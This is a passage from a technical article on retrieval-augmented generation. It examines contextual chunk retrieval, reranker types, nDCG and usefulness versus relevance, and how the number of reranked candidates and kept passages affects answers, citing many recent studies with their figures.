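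Anthropic gave Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model, each chunk together with its whole document and asked it to write a short context that would improve search. Anthropic added this context, usually 50 to 100 tokens, to the start of the chunk before embedding it and adding it to the BM25 index for keyword search. Storing the document between requests, instead of processing it again for each chunk, kept the estimated cost to $1.02 per million tokens of documents.

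A sample question in Anthropic's *Contextual Retrieval Appendix II* shows how this helps. It asks for the initials of a man who offered a detective help with the custody of his sons in exchange for information on Sherlock Holmes. The right chunk ends with a note signed "MH" but doesn't mention the custody offer. The generated context adds that detail, so the search can match the chunk to the question.

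The test collections were codebases, fiction and scientific papers. Anthropic measured the share of relevant chunks missing from the first 20 results, or 1 minus recall@20. With the best embedding model, the averages were:

| Search method | Missing from the top 20 | Reduction from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of plain chunks | 5.7% | |
| Embeddings of chunks with context | 3.7% | 35% |
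| The same, plus BM25 on chunks with context | 2.9% | 49% |
| The same, with a reranker choosing 20 of 150 candidates | 1.9% | 67% |

Only the first step isolates the effect of context. The second also adds keyword search, and the third adds a reranker, both of which could have helped plain chunks too. Anthropic wrote that better retrieval "directly translates to better performance in downstream tasks", but these figures measure only retrieval, not how often a generator gave unsupported answers before or after the change.

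Anthropic has since rerun part of the method with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on nine codebases and 248 questions in its updated notebook, *Enhancing RAG with contextual retrieval* (2024). The share of relevant chunks missing from the top 20 fell from 9.9% to 5.7% with context, and to about 2.6% with a reranker but no BM25. The relative reduction from context, about 43%, is larger than in the original.

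Independent tests have found smaller gains from adding context. In *Reconstructing Context*, Merola and Singh (2025) used a small open model to write the contexts for about 300 medical documents. With embedding search alone and their best embedding model, context raised nDCG@5 from 0.303 to 0.312. With BM25 and a reranker as well, it rose from 0.289 to 0.317. The test had only 50 questions, so differences of this size could be due to chance. They also compared generated answers on another dataset and found no notable difference, but the texts in that dataset were short extracts with little surrounding document to draw on.

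Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison of eight chunking methods in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*. On a million Wikipedia articles, recall@100 with generated context was within 0.4 points of plain 512-token windows for all three embedding models. Late chunking was between 0.7 and 5.2 points worse than the windows. They counted a search as successful if any chunk came from the right article, so their test could not detect whether context helped to find the right part of it. Generating context for a million documents would take more than two days, even with a model that writes 2,000 tokens per second.

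Kuehlkamp and colleagues did check whether retrieval found the right part of a document. Adding generated context to plain fixed windows raised the score from 0.098 to 0.114 on the research papers, but section-aligned chunks with nothing added scored 0.117. The added text also takes up room in the prompt if the generator receives it. When the researchers limited the retrieved text to 512 tokens and counted the context towards that limit, windows with context covered less of the evidence than plain ones.

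*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* suggests that many benchmarks show little benefit from using the surrounding document because most of their chunks make sense alone. For two of its own tests, a language model rewrote chunks about footballers and places to remove explicit mentions of their subject. Another test has 120 questions about a single insurance document that are ambiguous to anyone who does not know the document's structure. Across the benchmark, methods that used the surrounding document did far better than methods that did not. A staff handbook, where one line can apply to a whole chapter, is probably more like the insurance document than like Wikipedia.

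For such a document, heading paths are an easy first step because adding them requires no language model if the document already has headings. When Kuehlkamp and colleagues added them to section-aligned chunks, scores rose by about 0.01. To test whether any extra text would have helped as much, they also gave each chunk a heading path from a different document. The real paths scored higher on both collections, so their content mattered. If the path stays in the passage, the generator's input also shows that the sixteen weeks come from a chapter for employees. Kuehlkamp and colleagues did not generate any answers, so whether this would prevent the false answer is untested.

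## Reranking and the meaning of relevance

The second premise is that the passage with the answer remains after reranking and reaches the generator. Rerankers usually estimate relevance more accurately than retrievers do, but a relevant passage does not always help the generator.

### How a cross-encoder works

The standard reranker is a cross-encoder, a language model trained to output a relevance score instead of text. Its input is the question and one candidate passage, joined into a single text. The model's attention mechanism lets each word of the question affect how the model represents each word of the passage, and vice versa. A dual encoder cannot do this because it computes the passage's vector before anyone asks the question.

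On the handbook question, a cross-encoder processes "contractor" together with the sentence "This chapter applies to employees only", so it can give the passage a lower score because of the mismatch. This works only if that sentence and the sixteen-week figure are in the same chunk.

Reading the query and document together makes such distinctions easier to learn, but a model still has to learn them. *NevIR* (2023) tested this with pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Each pair has two questions, one for each document, and a model passes if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Cross-encoders did slightly better than chance, and all other model types did worse. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) then trained the models on examples of negation. Cross-encoders rose to about 75%, while dual encoders reached about 50%.

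The drawback is speed, since every pair needs its own pass through the model. If one pass took a millisecond, scoring 100 candidates would take a tenth of a second, but scoring a million chunks would take nearly 17 minutes per question.

### Pointwise, listwise and late-interaction rerankers

A cross-encoder is a pointwise reranker, meaning that it scores each candidate separately. General-purpose language models can also do this without further training. One method, YesNo, asks the model whether the passage is relevant and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Another, called UPR or QLM, measures how predictable the question is for a model that has just read the passage:

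score(*z*) = (1/|*q*|) · Σ log p(*q*_t | *z*, earlier tokens of *q*)

Here *z* is the passage, |*q*| is the number of tokens in the question, and *q*_t is the token at position *t*. A passage about contractors in Ireland makes a question about a contractor in Dublin more predictable, so it should score well.

In listwise reranking, the model processes the candidates together. RankGPT, the best-known method, puts them in one prompt with numbered labels, and the model outputs the labels in order of relevance. The ranking can take into account differences between passages, such as one covering contractors while another covers only employees. However, it can also depend on the order of the candidates in the prompt.

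The ColBERT model introduced late interaction, the multi-vector comparison described earlier. It computes the chunks' token vectors in advance and compares them with the question's. This is much faster than using a cross-encoder, but the question and the passage never go through the model together. After the training on negation, late-interaction models did no better than dual encoders.

| Type | Prepared in advance | Work for each question | Main cost |
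|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | Nothing | One pass per candidate, in parallel if hardware allows | Computation grows with *N* |
| Pointwise language model | Nothing | The same, usually with a much larger model | More computation per candidate |
| Listwise language model | Nothing | One long prompt, or several in sequence for a long list | Delay, since the model writes out the order token by token |
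| Late interaction | A vector for every token of every chunk | Encoding the question and comparing vectors | Storage |

Abdallah and colleagues applied two of these methods to their Google queries. With BM25 as the retriever, the share of questions whose first passage contained the answer rose from 22.1% to 36.8% with UPR and to 49.0% with RankGPT. With DPR as the retriever, RankGPT raised this share only from 48.7% to 50.5%. UPR lowered it to 44.2% but raised the share with an answer in the first five passages from 68.8% to 71.9%. For a pipeline that keeps five passages, the five-passage share matters more.

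### nDCG, worked through

The usual measure of a ranking is nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). Assessors first give each passage a relevance grade. The measure adds up the grades of the first *k* passages, with less weight for lower positions, and divides by the total for the best possible order:

DCG@*k* = Σ rel_i / log₂(*i* + 1)

nDCG@*k* = DCG@*k* / DCG@*k* of the ideal ranking

Here rel_i is the grade of the passage at position *i*. Suppose assessors grade five handbook passages for the contractor question. The appendix gets 2 because it answers the question. The employee leave chapter and a page on how contractors request leave each get 1 because they are on the subject, and the other two get 0.

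| Position | Weight | Before reranking (grade) | After reranking (grade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | Parental leave for employees (1) | Appendix on contractors (2) |
| 2 | 0.631 | Sick leave (0) | Parental leave for employees (1) |
| 3 | 0.500 | Dublin office hours (0) | Sick leave (0) |
| 4 | 0.431 | How contractors request leave (1) | How contractors request leave (1) |
| 5 | 0.387 | Appendix on contractors (2) | Dublin office hours (0) |

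Before reranking, DCG@5 is 1 + 0.431 + 2 × 0.387 = 2.20. Afterwards it is 2 + 0.631 + 0.431 = 3.06. The ideal order (grades 2, 1, 1, 0, 0) gives 3.13, so nDCG@5 rises from 0.70 to 0.98. If the system keeps two passages, the generator gets the answer only after reranking, so the earlier ranking fails completely for this pipeline despite its score of 0.70.

*LLM-Confidence Reranker* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared six rerankers on lists of ten candidates. The table shows average nDCG@5 over six datasets from the BEIR benchmark. Contriever is an embedding retriever. The first three rerankers prompt a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters, and the last three are much smaller models trained for ranking.

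| Reranker | BM25 candidates | Contriever candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 0.394 |
| YesNo | 0.174 | 0.228 |
| QLM | 0.232 | 0.317 |
| RankGPT | 0.239 | 0.394 |
| ColBERT | 0.279 | 0.419 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.282 | 0.424 |
| RankT5 | 0.296 | 0.445 |

The trained models all improved the ranking, while YesNo and QLM made it worse. RankGPT scored almost the same as no reranking on every dataset, so the model probably returned most lists in the order it received them. Abdallah and colleagues got large gains from RankGPT, which suggests that its value depends heavily on the language model it uses.

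### Relevance, usefulness and joint coverage

nDCG can only be as informative as the grades, and the grades record relevance, meaning that a passage is about the question. A pipeline needs passages that are useful, in that they change the answer for the better. It also needs joint coverage, which means that the kept passages together contain every necessary fact. The handbook shows how these can come apart.

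The employees' leave chapter is relevant enough for its grade of 1, but it is worse than useless for the contractor question because it makes the model more likely to wrongly answer "sixteen weeks".

A passage can also be useful without seeming relevant. Suppose the appendix grants four weeks of leave to "Schedule C workers", and a glossary elsewhere defines Schedule C as contractors in Ireland. A reranker would probably score the glossary low because it never mentions leave, but without it the generator lacks the information to identify who gets the four weeks.

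Joint coverage can fail even if every passage is relevant. If the manager asks how much less leave a contractor gets than an employee, the answer requires both figures. The employee's sixteen weeks might appear in the leave chapter, a summary, a list of common questions and two welcome letters. If assessors give these five passages the top grade, a list of all five has a perfect nDCG@5 of 1, but the generator never sees the contractor's four weeks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also criticise nDCG in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* because a list can get a perfect score even if its passages repeat one another, conflict or omit key evidence.

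It is less clear how often relevance and usefulness diverge in practice. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) found a small positive correlation between them, which weakened as the generator received more passages. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) varied only the order and selection of five candidates for 2,724 Google queries, and similarly found that nDCG was an unreliable guide to answer quality, especially when the generator received all five candidates instead of one.

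*Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) reports a negative relationship between relevance and correct answers. It compared prompts containing randomly chosen documents with prompts containing retrieved ones, on questions where only one of the two led to a correct answer. The prompt with the higher average relevance was the correct one less than a quarter of the time. This doesn't mean that builders should prefer irrelevant passages, because the test leaves out every question on which the two prompts did equally well, and *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* found no large gains from low relevance. A likely explanation is that a random document is easy to ignore, while a retrieved one that lacks the answer can mislead the generator.

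### Using the stability of sampled answers

Several recent methods try to measure usefulness directly by observing the generator. LCR, the method that Song and colleagues propose in *LLM-Confidence Reranker*, favours passages that make the generator's answers agree with one another. It works as follows:

1. The generator answers the question ten times without any passage, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
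2. A language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The share of answers in the largest group is the confidence, *c*(*q*).
3. The generator does the same with each candidate in the prompt, which gives *c*(*q*, *d*).
4. If *c*(*q*) is already high, the original order stands. Otherwise, candidates with high confidence move to the top and those with low confidence to the bottom.

In the paper's example, a model asked who the US president is gives the same answer in three of five samples. Adding a passage about Trump's 2025 inauguration raises this to five of five, and adding one that falsely names Elon Musk lowers it to two.

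A successor method, CAR (Confidence-Aware Reranking), uses the change in confidence:

Δ(*q*, *d*) = *c*(*q*, *d*) − *c*(*q*)

The change is more informative than *c*(*q*, *d*) alone, because an easy question gets consistent answers whatever the passage. CAR promotes a candidate if Δ reaches a chosen margin, demotes it if Δ is at least that far below zero, and otherwise leaves it in a middle group. Candidates keep their original order within each group. With *j* samples per prompt and *N* candidates, a question needs up to *j*(1 + *N*) generated answers. For ten samples and ten candidates, that is up to 110 answers, plus the comparisons that group them by meaning.

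In *CAR*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 21 combinations of dataset and initial ranking, using BM25 candidates. nDCG@5 rose by an average of 5.5% relative to the starting score. Most of this came from YesNo, which improved by 29.9%, while the three trained rerankers improved by at most 0.1%. LCR shows the same pattern. Its largest average gain on BEIR with BM25 was 20.6%, also for YesNo, while trained rerankers gained about 1%, even with thresholds chosen to give the best scores. A builder who already has a good cross-encoder would therefore gain very little from the extra generation.

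Stability also has a weakness that matters for unsupported answers, because a generator can be "stably wrong", as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the generator guesses at the contractor question without passages, and only three of its ten answers agree. All ten might be "sixteen weeks" with the employees' chapter in the prompt, and "four weeks" with the appendix. Δ is 0.7 for both passages, so CAR promotes both and keeps them in their original order, possibly with the wrong one first.

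### Training on the generator's answers

If the correct answers are known during training, developers can reward a reranker for helping the generator reach them. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method called RRPO. The reranker picks passages one at a time from 100 BM25 candidates. After each pick, the generator answers using the passages chosen so far, and the reranker receives the reward

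*R* = EM + F1 + Hit

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference answer. F1 measures how much the two answers' words overlap, from 0 to 1. Hit is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and −1 otherwise. Training leaves the generator unchanged. It compares this reward with the reward the original reranker's top choices would have produced, and makes selections with a higher reward more likely.

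The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for their best reranker. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and AmbigNQ questions are Google queries reworded to remove ambiguity.

| | HotpotQA | AmbigNQ |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 only | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| With the gte reranker | 41.2 | 48.6 |
| With the gte reranker after RRPO | 43.2 | 49.7 |

The ordinary reranker provided most of the improvement, and the feedback added one or two points. The gains on HotpotQA carried over to generators not used in training, including GPT-4o. Reranking can also make results worse. A small Qwen3 reranker lowered the HotpotQA score from 35.4 to 25.7, and RRPO recovered only two points of the loss.

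The reward resembles the benchmarks that encourage guessing, because an abstention scores −1, the same as a wrong answer that shares no words with the reference. The reward therefore does not favor passages that lead the generator to abstain over passages that lead it to an unsupported answer. The reranker also receives the full reward if a passage merely prompts the generator to recall the right answer from memory, which would violate a context-only instruction.

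Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, use feedback for a different purpose. Their method, BAR-RAG, trains a selector to choose sets of five passages, out of 25, that the generator finds difficult but manageable. For each set, the generator answers ten times. If *p* is the share of correct answers, the main part of the selector's reward is

*R* = min(*p*/0.5, (1 − *p*)/0.5)

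This is 1 when the generator is right half the time, 0.2 when it is right nine times in ten, and 0 when it is always right or always wrong. Sun and colleagues train the generator on the sets that the selector chooses. For the handbook, a good training set might contain the appendix surrounded by pages on employees' leave. After training, they discard the selector, and the generator answers from ordinary retrieved passages. So BAR-RAG improves how the generator uses passages but does not change the ranking in the running pipeline.

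With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, exact match averaged 26.9% across seven question sets for plain retrieval and 28.0% with a conventional reranker. Training the generator on ordinary retrieved passages raised the average to 31.8%, and BAR-RAG reached 39.1%. On three of the sets, removing BAR-RAG's reward for medium difficulty lowered its average from 44.2% to 40.2%, so the choice of passages contributed to the gain.

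The generator's reward gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. Training with this reward may make the model better at using difficult passages (a lower *m* in the earlier formula) but also readier to answer when the passages are insufficient (a higher *g*). Sun and colleagues did not test this.

### Selecting a set

LCR and CAR score passages separately, so they can miss the value of the glossary, which helps only in combination with the appendix. Jiang and colleagues evaluate the whole set instead. For each question, language models write a rubric of specific criteria based on the question and its reference answer. Another language model then scores the selected passages on nine properties. Some apply to individual passages, such as relevance, and others to the set, such as whether the passages complement one another and whether a model with no other knowledge could work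 out the answer from them.

In a test of 12 rerankers on 2,061 questions that require several documents, SetR and Rank4Gen, which choose a document set of variable size, had the highest overall scores. SetR did best, with about 46% of the available points. All 12 rerankers scored above 92% on avoiding contradictions, but none scored above about 28% on complementarity. On longer research questions, where an agent searched repeatedly, SetR and Rank4Gen did about as well as no reranking, and rerankers that reason before ranking did best.

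Jiang and colleagues also gave the rubric to a language model and had it select the passages, a method they call Rubric4Setwise. On the shorter questions, the results were:

| Selection method | Passages kept (average) | F1 of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 5 | 21.1 |
| BGE cross-encoder | 5 | 22.3 |
| SetR | 2.75 | 28.7 |
| Rubric4Setwise | 2.66 | 29.3 |

Rubric4Setwise derives its criteria partly from the reference answer, which a real system does not have, so it is not usable in practice. Its score suggests what selection could achieve with very good criteria. SetR scores close to it without using the reference answer, and beats the conventional rerankers with about half as many passages.

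### Did anyone measure unsupported answers?

None of the studies of LCR, CAR, RRPO, BAR-RAG and Rubric4Setwise reports a rate of unsupported answers. The LCR study measured only ranking, although Song and colleagues write that LCR reduces the risk of hallucination. The CAR study added a small test of answer accuracy, in which the average F1 rose from 14.7 to 15.2. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues measured both accuracy and the quality of the selected passages.

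Sun and colleagues came closest to testing support. They removed the passages that their trained generator had cited and asked the same questions again. On Google queries, exact match fell from 46.9% to 20.4%, but it was 47.3% when they kept only the cited passages. Most correct answers therefore depended on the cited text. The remaining 20.4% could have come from the other passages or from memory, since the untrained model got 13.4% right with no passages.

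Other studies look at citations, which are easier to check than whole answers. *Faithful in Steps* (2026), on questions about text and images, found that systems with reranking gave better citations than those that relied on prompting or searched for sources after answering. *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (2026) trains the reranker on how much each passage contributes to the generator's output, which it estimates by altering the passages and seeing how the output changes.

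*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared the faithfulness scores of cross-encoder reranking and other search methods. Reranking scored 0.902 and plain embedding search 0.897, a difference well within the margin of error. The study credits its prompt, which told the model to use only the retrieved passages. But the score penalizes only claims that contradict the passages, so the model can add a claim from memory without penalty if the passages do not cover it. With no passages, the model scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. The result therefore cannot show whether reranking or the prompt reduces unsupported claims.

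*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) measured the share of answers with unsupported claims. The system's training reward includes an estimate of hallucination risk based on the model's internal attention. The share was 10.7 percentage points lower than in an earlier multi-agent system with Qwen3-8B, 5.6 points lower with Llama3-8B and 3.3 points lower with Llama2-13B. These figures compare whole systems, so it is unclear how much of the reduction, if any, came from better passage selection.

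## How many candidates to rerank and how many passages to keep

Even with a good reranker, a pipeline can lose the answer through a poor choice of how many candidates to rerank (*N*) or how many passages to keep (*k*). Anthropic's contextual retrieval test used *N* = 150 and *k* = 20. A larger *N* means more reranking work, and a larger *k* means a longer prompt.

### The recall ceiling

If one passage answers each question, recall@*N* is a ceiling on how often that passage reaches the generator. A perfect reranker would always reach the ceiling, so enlarging the pool could only help it. For a real one, every added candidate is another chance for a wrong passage to outrank the right one. The result is a product:

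share of questions whose passage is kept = recall@*N* × keep rate

The keep rate is the share of cases in which the right passage, once in the pool, finishes among the top *k*. These invented figures show what can happen:

| Pool (*N*) | Recall@*N* | Keep rate | Passage reaches the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| 100 | 90% | 75% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 60% | 58.2% |

The largest pool has the worst outcome despite having the best recall. Its keep rate would have to be at least 69.6% to match the pool of 100. With the earlier invented rates for the generator (*m* = 0.02 and *g* = 0.5), unsupported answers would make up about 20%, 18% and 22% of responses for the three pools, respectively.

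The keep rate falls faster when the reranker misjudges pairs more often. If one wrong candidate in a hundred scores higher than the right passage, about one will rank above it in a pool of 100 and about ten in a pool of 1,000. A system that keeps five passages will usually retain the right one with the smaller pool and lose it with the larger one.

This calculation assumes that all wrong candidates are equally hard to reject. Those far down the retriever's list should be easier to reject, since they have less to do with the question. If so, the keep rate should level off, and large pools should be harmless apart from the extra computation.

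### When a larger pool makes results worse

Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) tested that expectation in *Drowning in Documents*. They used five rerankers to reorder pools of up to 5,000 documents retrieved by BM25 and two commercial embedding models. The eight datasets included scientific claims, company filings and questions about software documentation. They measured recall@10 after reranking.

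Reranking fewer than 100 documents improved recall in most cases. Beyond that, recall usually fell, often below what the embedding model achieved alone. The gap between the rerankers and a hypothetical perfect one widened as the number of documents grew.

Rerankers do not always reject unrelated text. For a query about lysine acetylation in human proteins, the embedding model ranked a relevant paper second. The reranker moved that paper down to 40th and moved a comment on cell division up from 3,338th to sixth. For a query about children in Gabon, another reranker preferred a garbled text about a dishwashing sink. These mistakes probably happen because developers train rerankers mostly on plausible candidates, so scores for unrelated text are unreliable.

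On the three company datasets, however, results from reranking BM25's candidates kept improving as the pool grew. The embedding models were nearly twice as effective as BM25 there, so many relevant documents were still in BM25's lower ranks. A general-purpose language model that ranked documents in overlapping groups of 20 was also more robust than the five rerankers.

Jacob and colleagues deliberately tested an extreme case, limiting the irrelevant documents to 10,000 per dataset, so a pool of 5,000 candidates could be half the collection. Their 2024 text described recall as falling "precipitously", while the abstract they revised in July 2025 describes a gradual decline that can eventually make results worse. More relevant to ordinary pipelines, reranking additional candidates often stopped improving results at around 100.

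Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a steeper fall in *BRIGHT+*, a cleaned-up version of a benchmark whose questions require some reasoning to match to the right text. Their reranker was MiniLM, a small cross-encoder trained on web searches. The table shows nDCG@10 scores, out of 100, averaged over seven subjects.

| Retriever | No reranker | MiniLM, 10 candidates | MiniLM, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
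| BM25 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 18.6 |
| BGE | 31.5 | 28.2 | 18.4 |
| GritLM | 41.3 | 33.8 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2 | 42.6 | 35.7 | 18.2 |

The middle column is doubtful because the paper's appendix gives the same figures for MiniLM with ten candidates as for no reranker. This doesn't affect the drop from the first column to the last. With 100 candidates, all four retrievers score about 18 because the reranker's ordering has almost completely replaced theirs, and on these questions its ordering is much worse than that of the three embedding models.

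Both of these studies measured ranking, while *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of the answers. Its reranker, RubricRanker, is a language model with 8 billion parameters that processes all the candidates together and selects a set. As the number of candidates rose from 10 to 50 in steps of 10, answers generally improved at first, then levelled off or got slightly worse beyond 30 candidates on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about websites, and beyond 40 on HotpotQA.

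They suggest that most relevant documents had already been found by then, and that a very long input makes this kind of reranker less accurate. Its training may also play a part, because the lists it was trained on had between 10 and 40 candidates, fewer than the 50 used here.

### When a larger pool changes almost nothing

*Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (Tatar and Şener, November 2026) compares two common pool sizes, the first 50 and the first 100 search results. An embedding model searched 5,183 scientific abstracts for evidence on 300 claims. Two commercial services, Jev and OpenAI's Decisions interface, then scored each result in the pool separately.

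| | 50 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the pool | 0.874 | 0.897 |
| Recall@5 after Jev | 0.826 | 0.831 |
| Recall@5 after OpenAI | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| nDCG@10 after Jev | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| nDCG@10 after OpenAI | 0.754 | 0.753 |

Doubling the pool doubled the amount of scoring and raised the maximum achievable score by 2.3 points, but little of that gain appeared in the final ranking. The 95% confidence intervals for all four changes in the final measures include zero. For Jev's recall@5, the interval runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 2.3, so a small benefit remains possible.

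The extra 50 candidates included a relevant document for only eight of the 300 claims. The services score each document separately, so the first 50 kept their relative order, and any change came from added documents ranking above some of them. With Jev, nDCG@10 improved for six claims, fell for 16 and stayed the same for 278. Some of the added documents may have been relevant but unlabelled, in which case the falls are partly an artefact of the labels.

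### When a larger pool helps

*Rerank Before You Reason*, by Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026), studies search agents, which issue many queries for one question. After each query, a reranker reordered the first 10, 20 or 50 results, and the agent received the top five. The test used 830 difficult research questions and a fixed document collection. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b as both agent and reranker, at two levels of agent reasoning.

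| Candidates reranked | Accuracy, medium reasoning | Seconds per question | Accuracy, high reasoning | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 9.0 | 51.2% | 184.7 |
| 10 | 48.7% | 11.7 | 54.7% | 175.8 |
| 20 | 54.0% | 16.3 | 59.0% | 168.3 |
| 50 | 58.0% | 60.0 | 63.4% | 150.7 |

Accuracy was still rising at 50 candidates. An agent with medium reasoning and 50 candidates was more accurate than one with high reasoning and no reranker, and took about a third of the time. At high reasoning, the deepest reranking also made the system faster, partly because the agent needed fewer searches. Each setting was tested only once, but the gains are large and appear at every level of reasoning.

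Reranking had a lot to improve because the first search was poor. When Sharifymoghaddam and Lin searched once with the original question, the retriever's top five results held only 15% of the documents with evidence. Reranking 50 candidates raised this to 32% with the best setting. A much smaller cross-encoder, with 0.6 billion parameters, also kept improving results as the number of candidates rose to 50. It raised the accuracy of the smaller agent, gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning, from 41.4% to 52.9%.

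*Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reranker. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 raised nDCG@10 from 33 to 40, with gains at every step. MiniLM's collapse at 100 candidates is therefore probably due more to a weak reranker than to the number of candidates.

Yang and Zhao (2026) tested finer steps in *RidgeRank*, a method for ranking images of document pages. The table gives nDCG@5 scores (out of 100) for two versions built on different language models. Without reranking, the score was 60.9.

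| Candidates | RidgeRank (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | RidgeRank (GLM-4.1V-9B) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.7 | 65.2 |
| 10 | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| 20 | 69.0 | 71.1 |
| 50 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 70.5 |

Most of the gain comes by 20 candidates, and neither version loses much by 100. One reason may be that RidgeRank does not rely on the reranker alone. It ranks by a weighted sum of both stages' scores:

score = (1 − *w*) · *b* + *w* · *r*

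Here *b* is the retriever's score and *r* is the reranker's. The system first rescales each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the question's candidates. A text that the retriever ranked 90th has a low *b*, so a single odd score from the reranker is less likely to lift it to the top.

Yang and Zhao also tried this with a full-size cross-encoder on 24 combinations of dataset and retriever. A mixture beat the cross-encoder alone in every case, by 1.5 points on average, and the median best *w* was 0.80. They chose these weights with hindsight, which somewhat overstates the mixture's advantage. But the formula is very easy to try, and it is meant to address the failure that Jacob and colleagues found.

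These results suggest that reranking a larger pool of candidates helps when the retriever often ranks the answer low and the reranker is clearly better at ranking passages. With a good retriever and a weak reranker, a larger pool can make performance much worse.

### The best pool differs between questions

An average can hide the fact that some questions need much larger pools than others. In *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the relevance of results for 1,000 individual web queries, and computed DCG@10 at pool sizes up to 1,000. They define a query's optimal depth as the smallest pool size that gives the highest score for that query.

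As more candidates were reranked, results for some queries improved steadily, some levelled off early, and others got worse. More reranking did not reliably help with "Where is the Clackamas County Fair held?", for example. If the system knew the best number of candidates to rerank for each query, the average score would be over 7% higher than with 1,000 candidates for every query, with a fifth of the reranking. This overstates the achievable gain, because picking the best number after seeing the scores also picks up chance fluctuations.

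Predicting the right depth in advance proved hard. Huo and colleagues tried 11 standard measures of query difficulty with BM25 and a cross-encoder. The best measure cut the average pool from 1,000 to 511 without loss, and most saved far less. Having a language model grade the first ten results cut it to 331, but the grading requires extra computation. With SPLADE, a stronger retriever that learns which words matter, the best pool size averaged only about 20 with the same cross-encoder. They conclude that a fixed pool of about 20 is usually adequate when the retriever is good.

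### How many passages to keep

For a fixed ranking, raising *k* can raise *s*, the share of questions for which the kept passages suffice, but never lower it. Some questions, such as the earlier one comparing a contractor's leave with an employee's, usually need more than one passage.

The extra passages can also increase *m*, the rate at which the generator misuses sufficient passages, because they add near-miss text that it can mistake for the answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that going from five passages to ten raises *s* from 0.80 to 0.85 and *m* from 0.02 to 0.05, while *g* stays at 0.5. Unsupported answers then rise slightly, from 11.6% to 11.8%. If the model never refuses needlessly, supported answers also rise, from 78.4% to 80.8%, because the larger *k* mainly replaces abstentions with supported answers. The value of *k* that gives the highest accuracy may therefore not give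 the fewest unsupported answers.

In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) found that answers from many long-context models first improved and then worsened as the number of retrieved passages grew. They attributed much of the decline to hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but do not contain the answer.

The number of passages that gives the highest accuracy depends on the retriever. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three retrievers with up to five documents. Accuracy was highest with one or two documents from the ECG retriever and with about three from ColBERT. With BM25, the weakest retriever, accuracy was still rising at five. The paper attributes this to good retrievers usually putting the answer first, so that further documents add only noise, whereas the first useful document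 from a poor retriever may be the second or fifth. By the same logic, a good reranker should allow a smaller *k*, which fits the earlier finding that SetR did best with fewer than three passages on average.

These results measure accuracy. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026) tested support by varying only *k*, using a small language model that runs on local hardware. Faithfulness, a score for how well the retrieved text backs the answer, stayed fairly stable at low *k* and declined beyond ten passages. Answer relevance hardly changed, so a builder who tracked only that score would have missed the decline. It measures how closely the answer resembles the question, which means a plausible invention can score well.

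Newer models handle long prompts much better, but improvement has been uneven. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. As the input grew, they could usually still reproduce the relevant text, but they solved far fewer of the problems that depended on it. *SagaScale* (2026) tested models with questions about whole novels. Among models that accept up to a million tokens, most became less accurate as the books got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy held steady.

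In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had to find a single fact in texts of 800,000 to a million tokens. Both answered correctly in all 16 trials at each length. The older GPT-4.1 answered 14 to 16 of the 16 correctly when asked only for the answer, and 12 or 13 when it also had to supply the evidence.

None of these three tests varied *k*. Twenty passages of 300 tokens come to only 6,000 tokens, which is short by the standards of these tests, so length alone is unlikely to cause errors for a strong current model in an ordinary pipeline. But a reranker fills the prompt with the passages in the collection that look most like answers, whereas a long document typically contains little text that could be mistaken for the fact hidden in it. The 2024 peak may therefore have moved or flattened for the newest models, but success at a million tokens doesn't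 show that they can read 50 passages that look relevant but lack the answer without being misled.

### Choosing N and k on one's own questions

The best values depend on the retriever, reranker, generator and documents, so builders have to measure them. The following procedure saves computation by running the generator only in the last step.

1. Collect a few hundred real questions and mark every passage that each answer needs. Include some questions that the documents cannot answer. Set a third of them aside.
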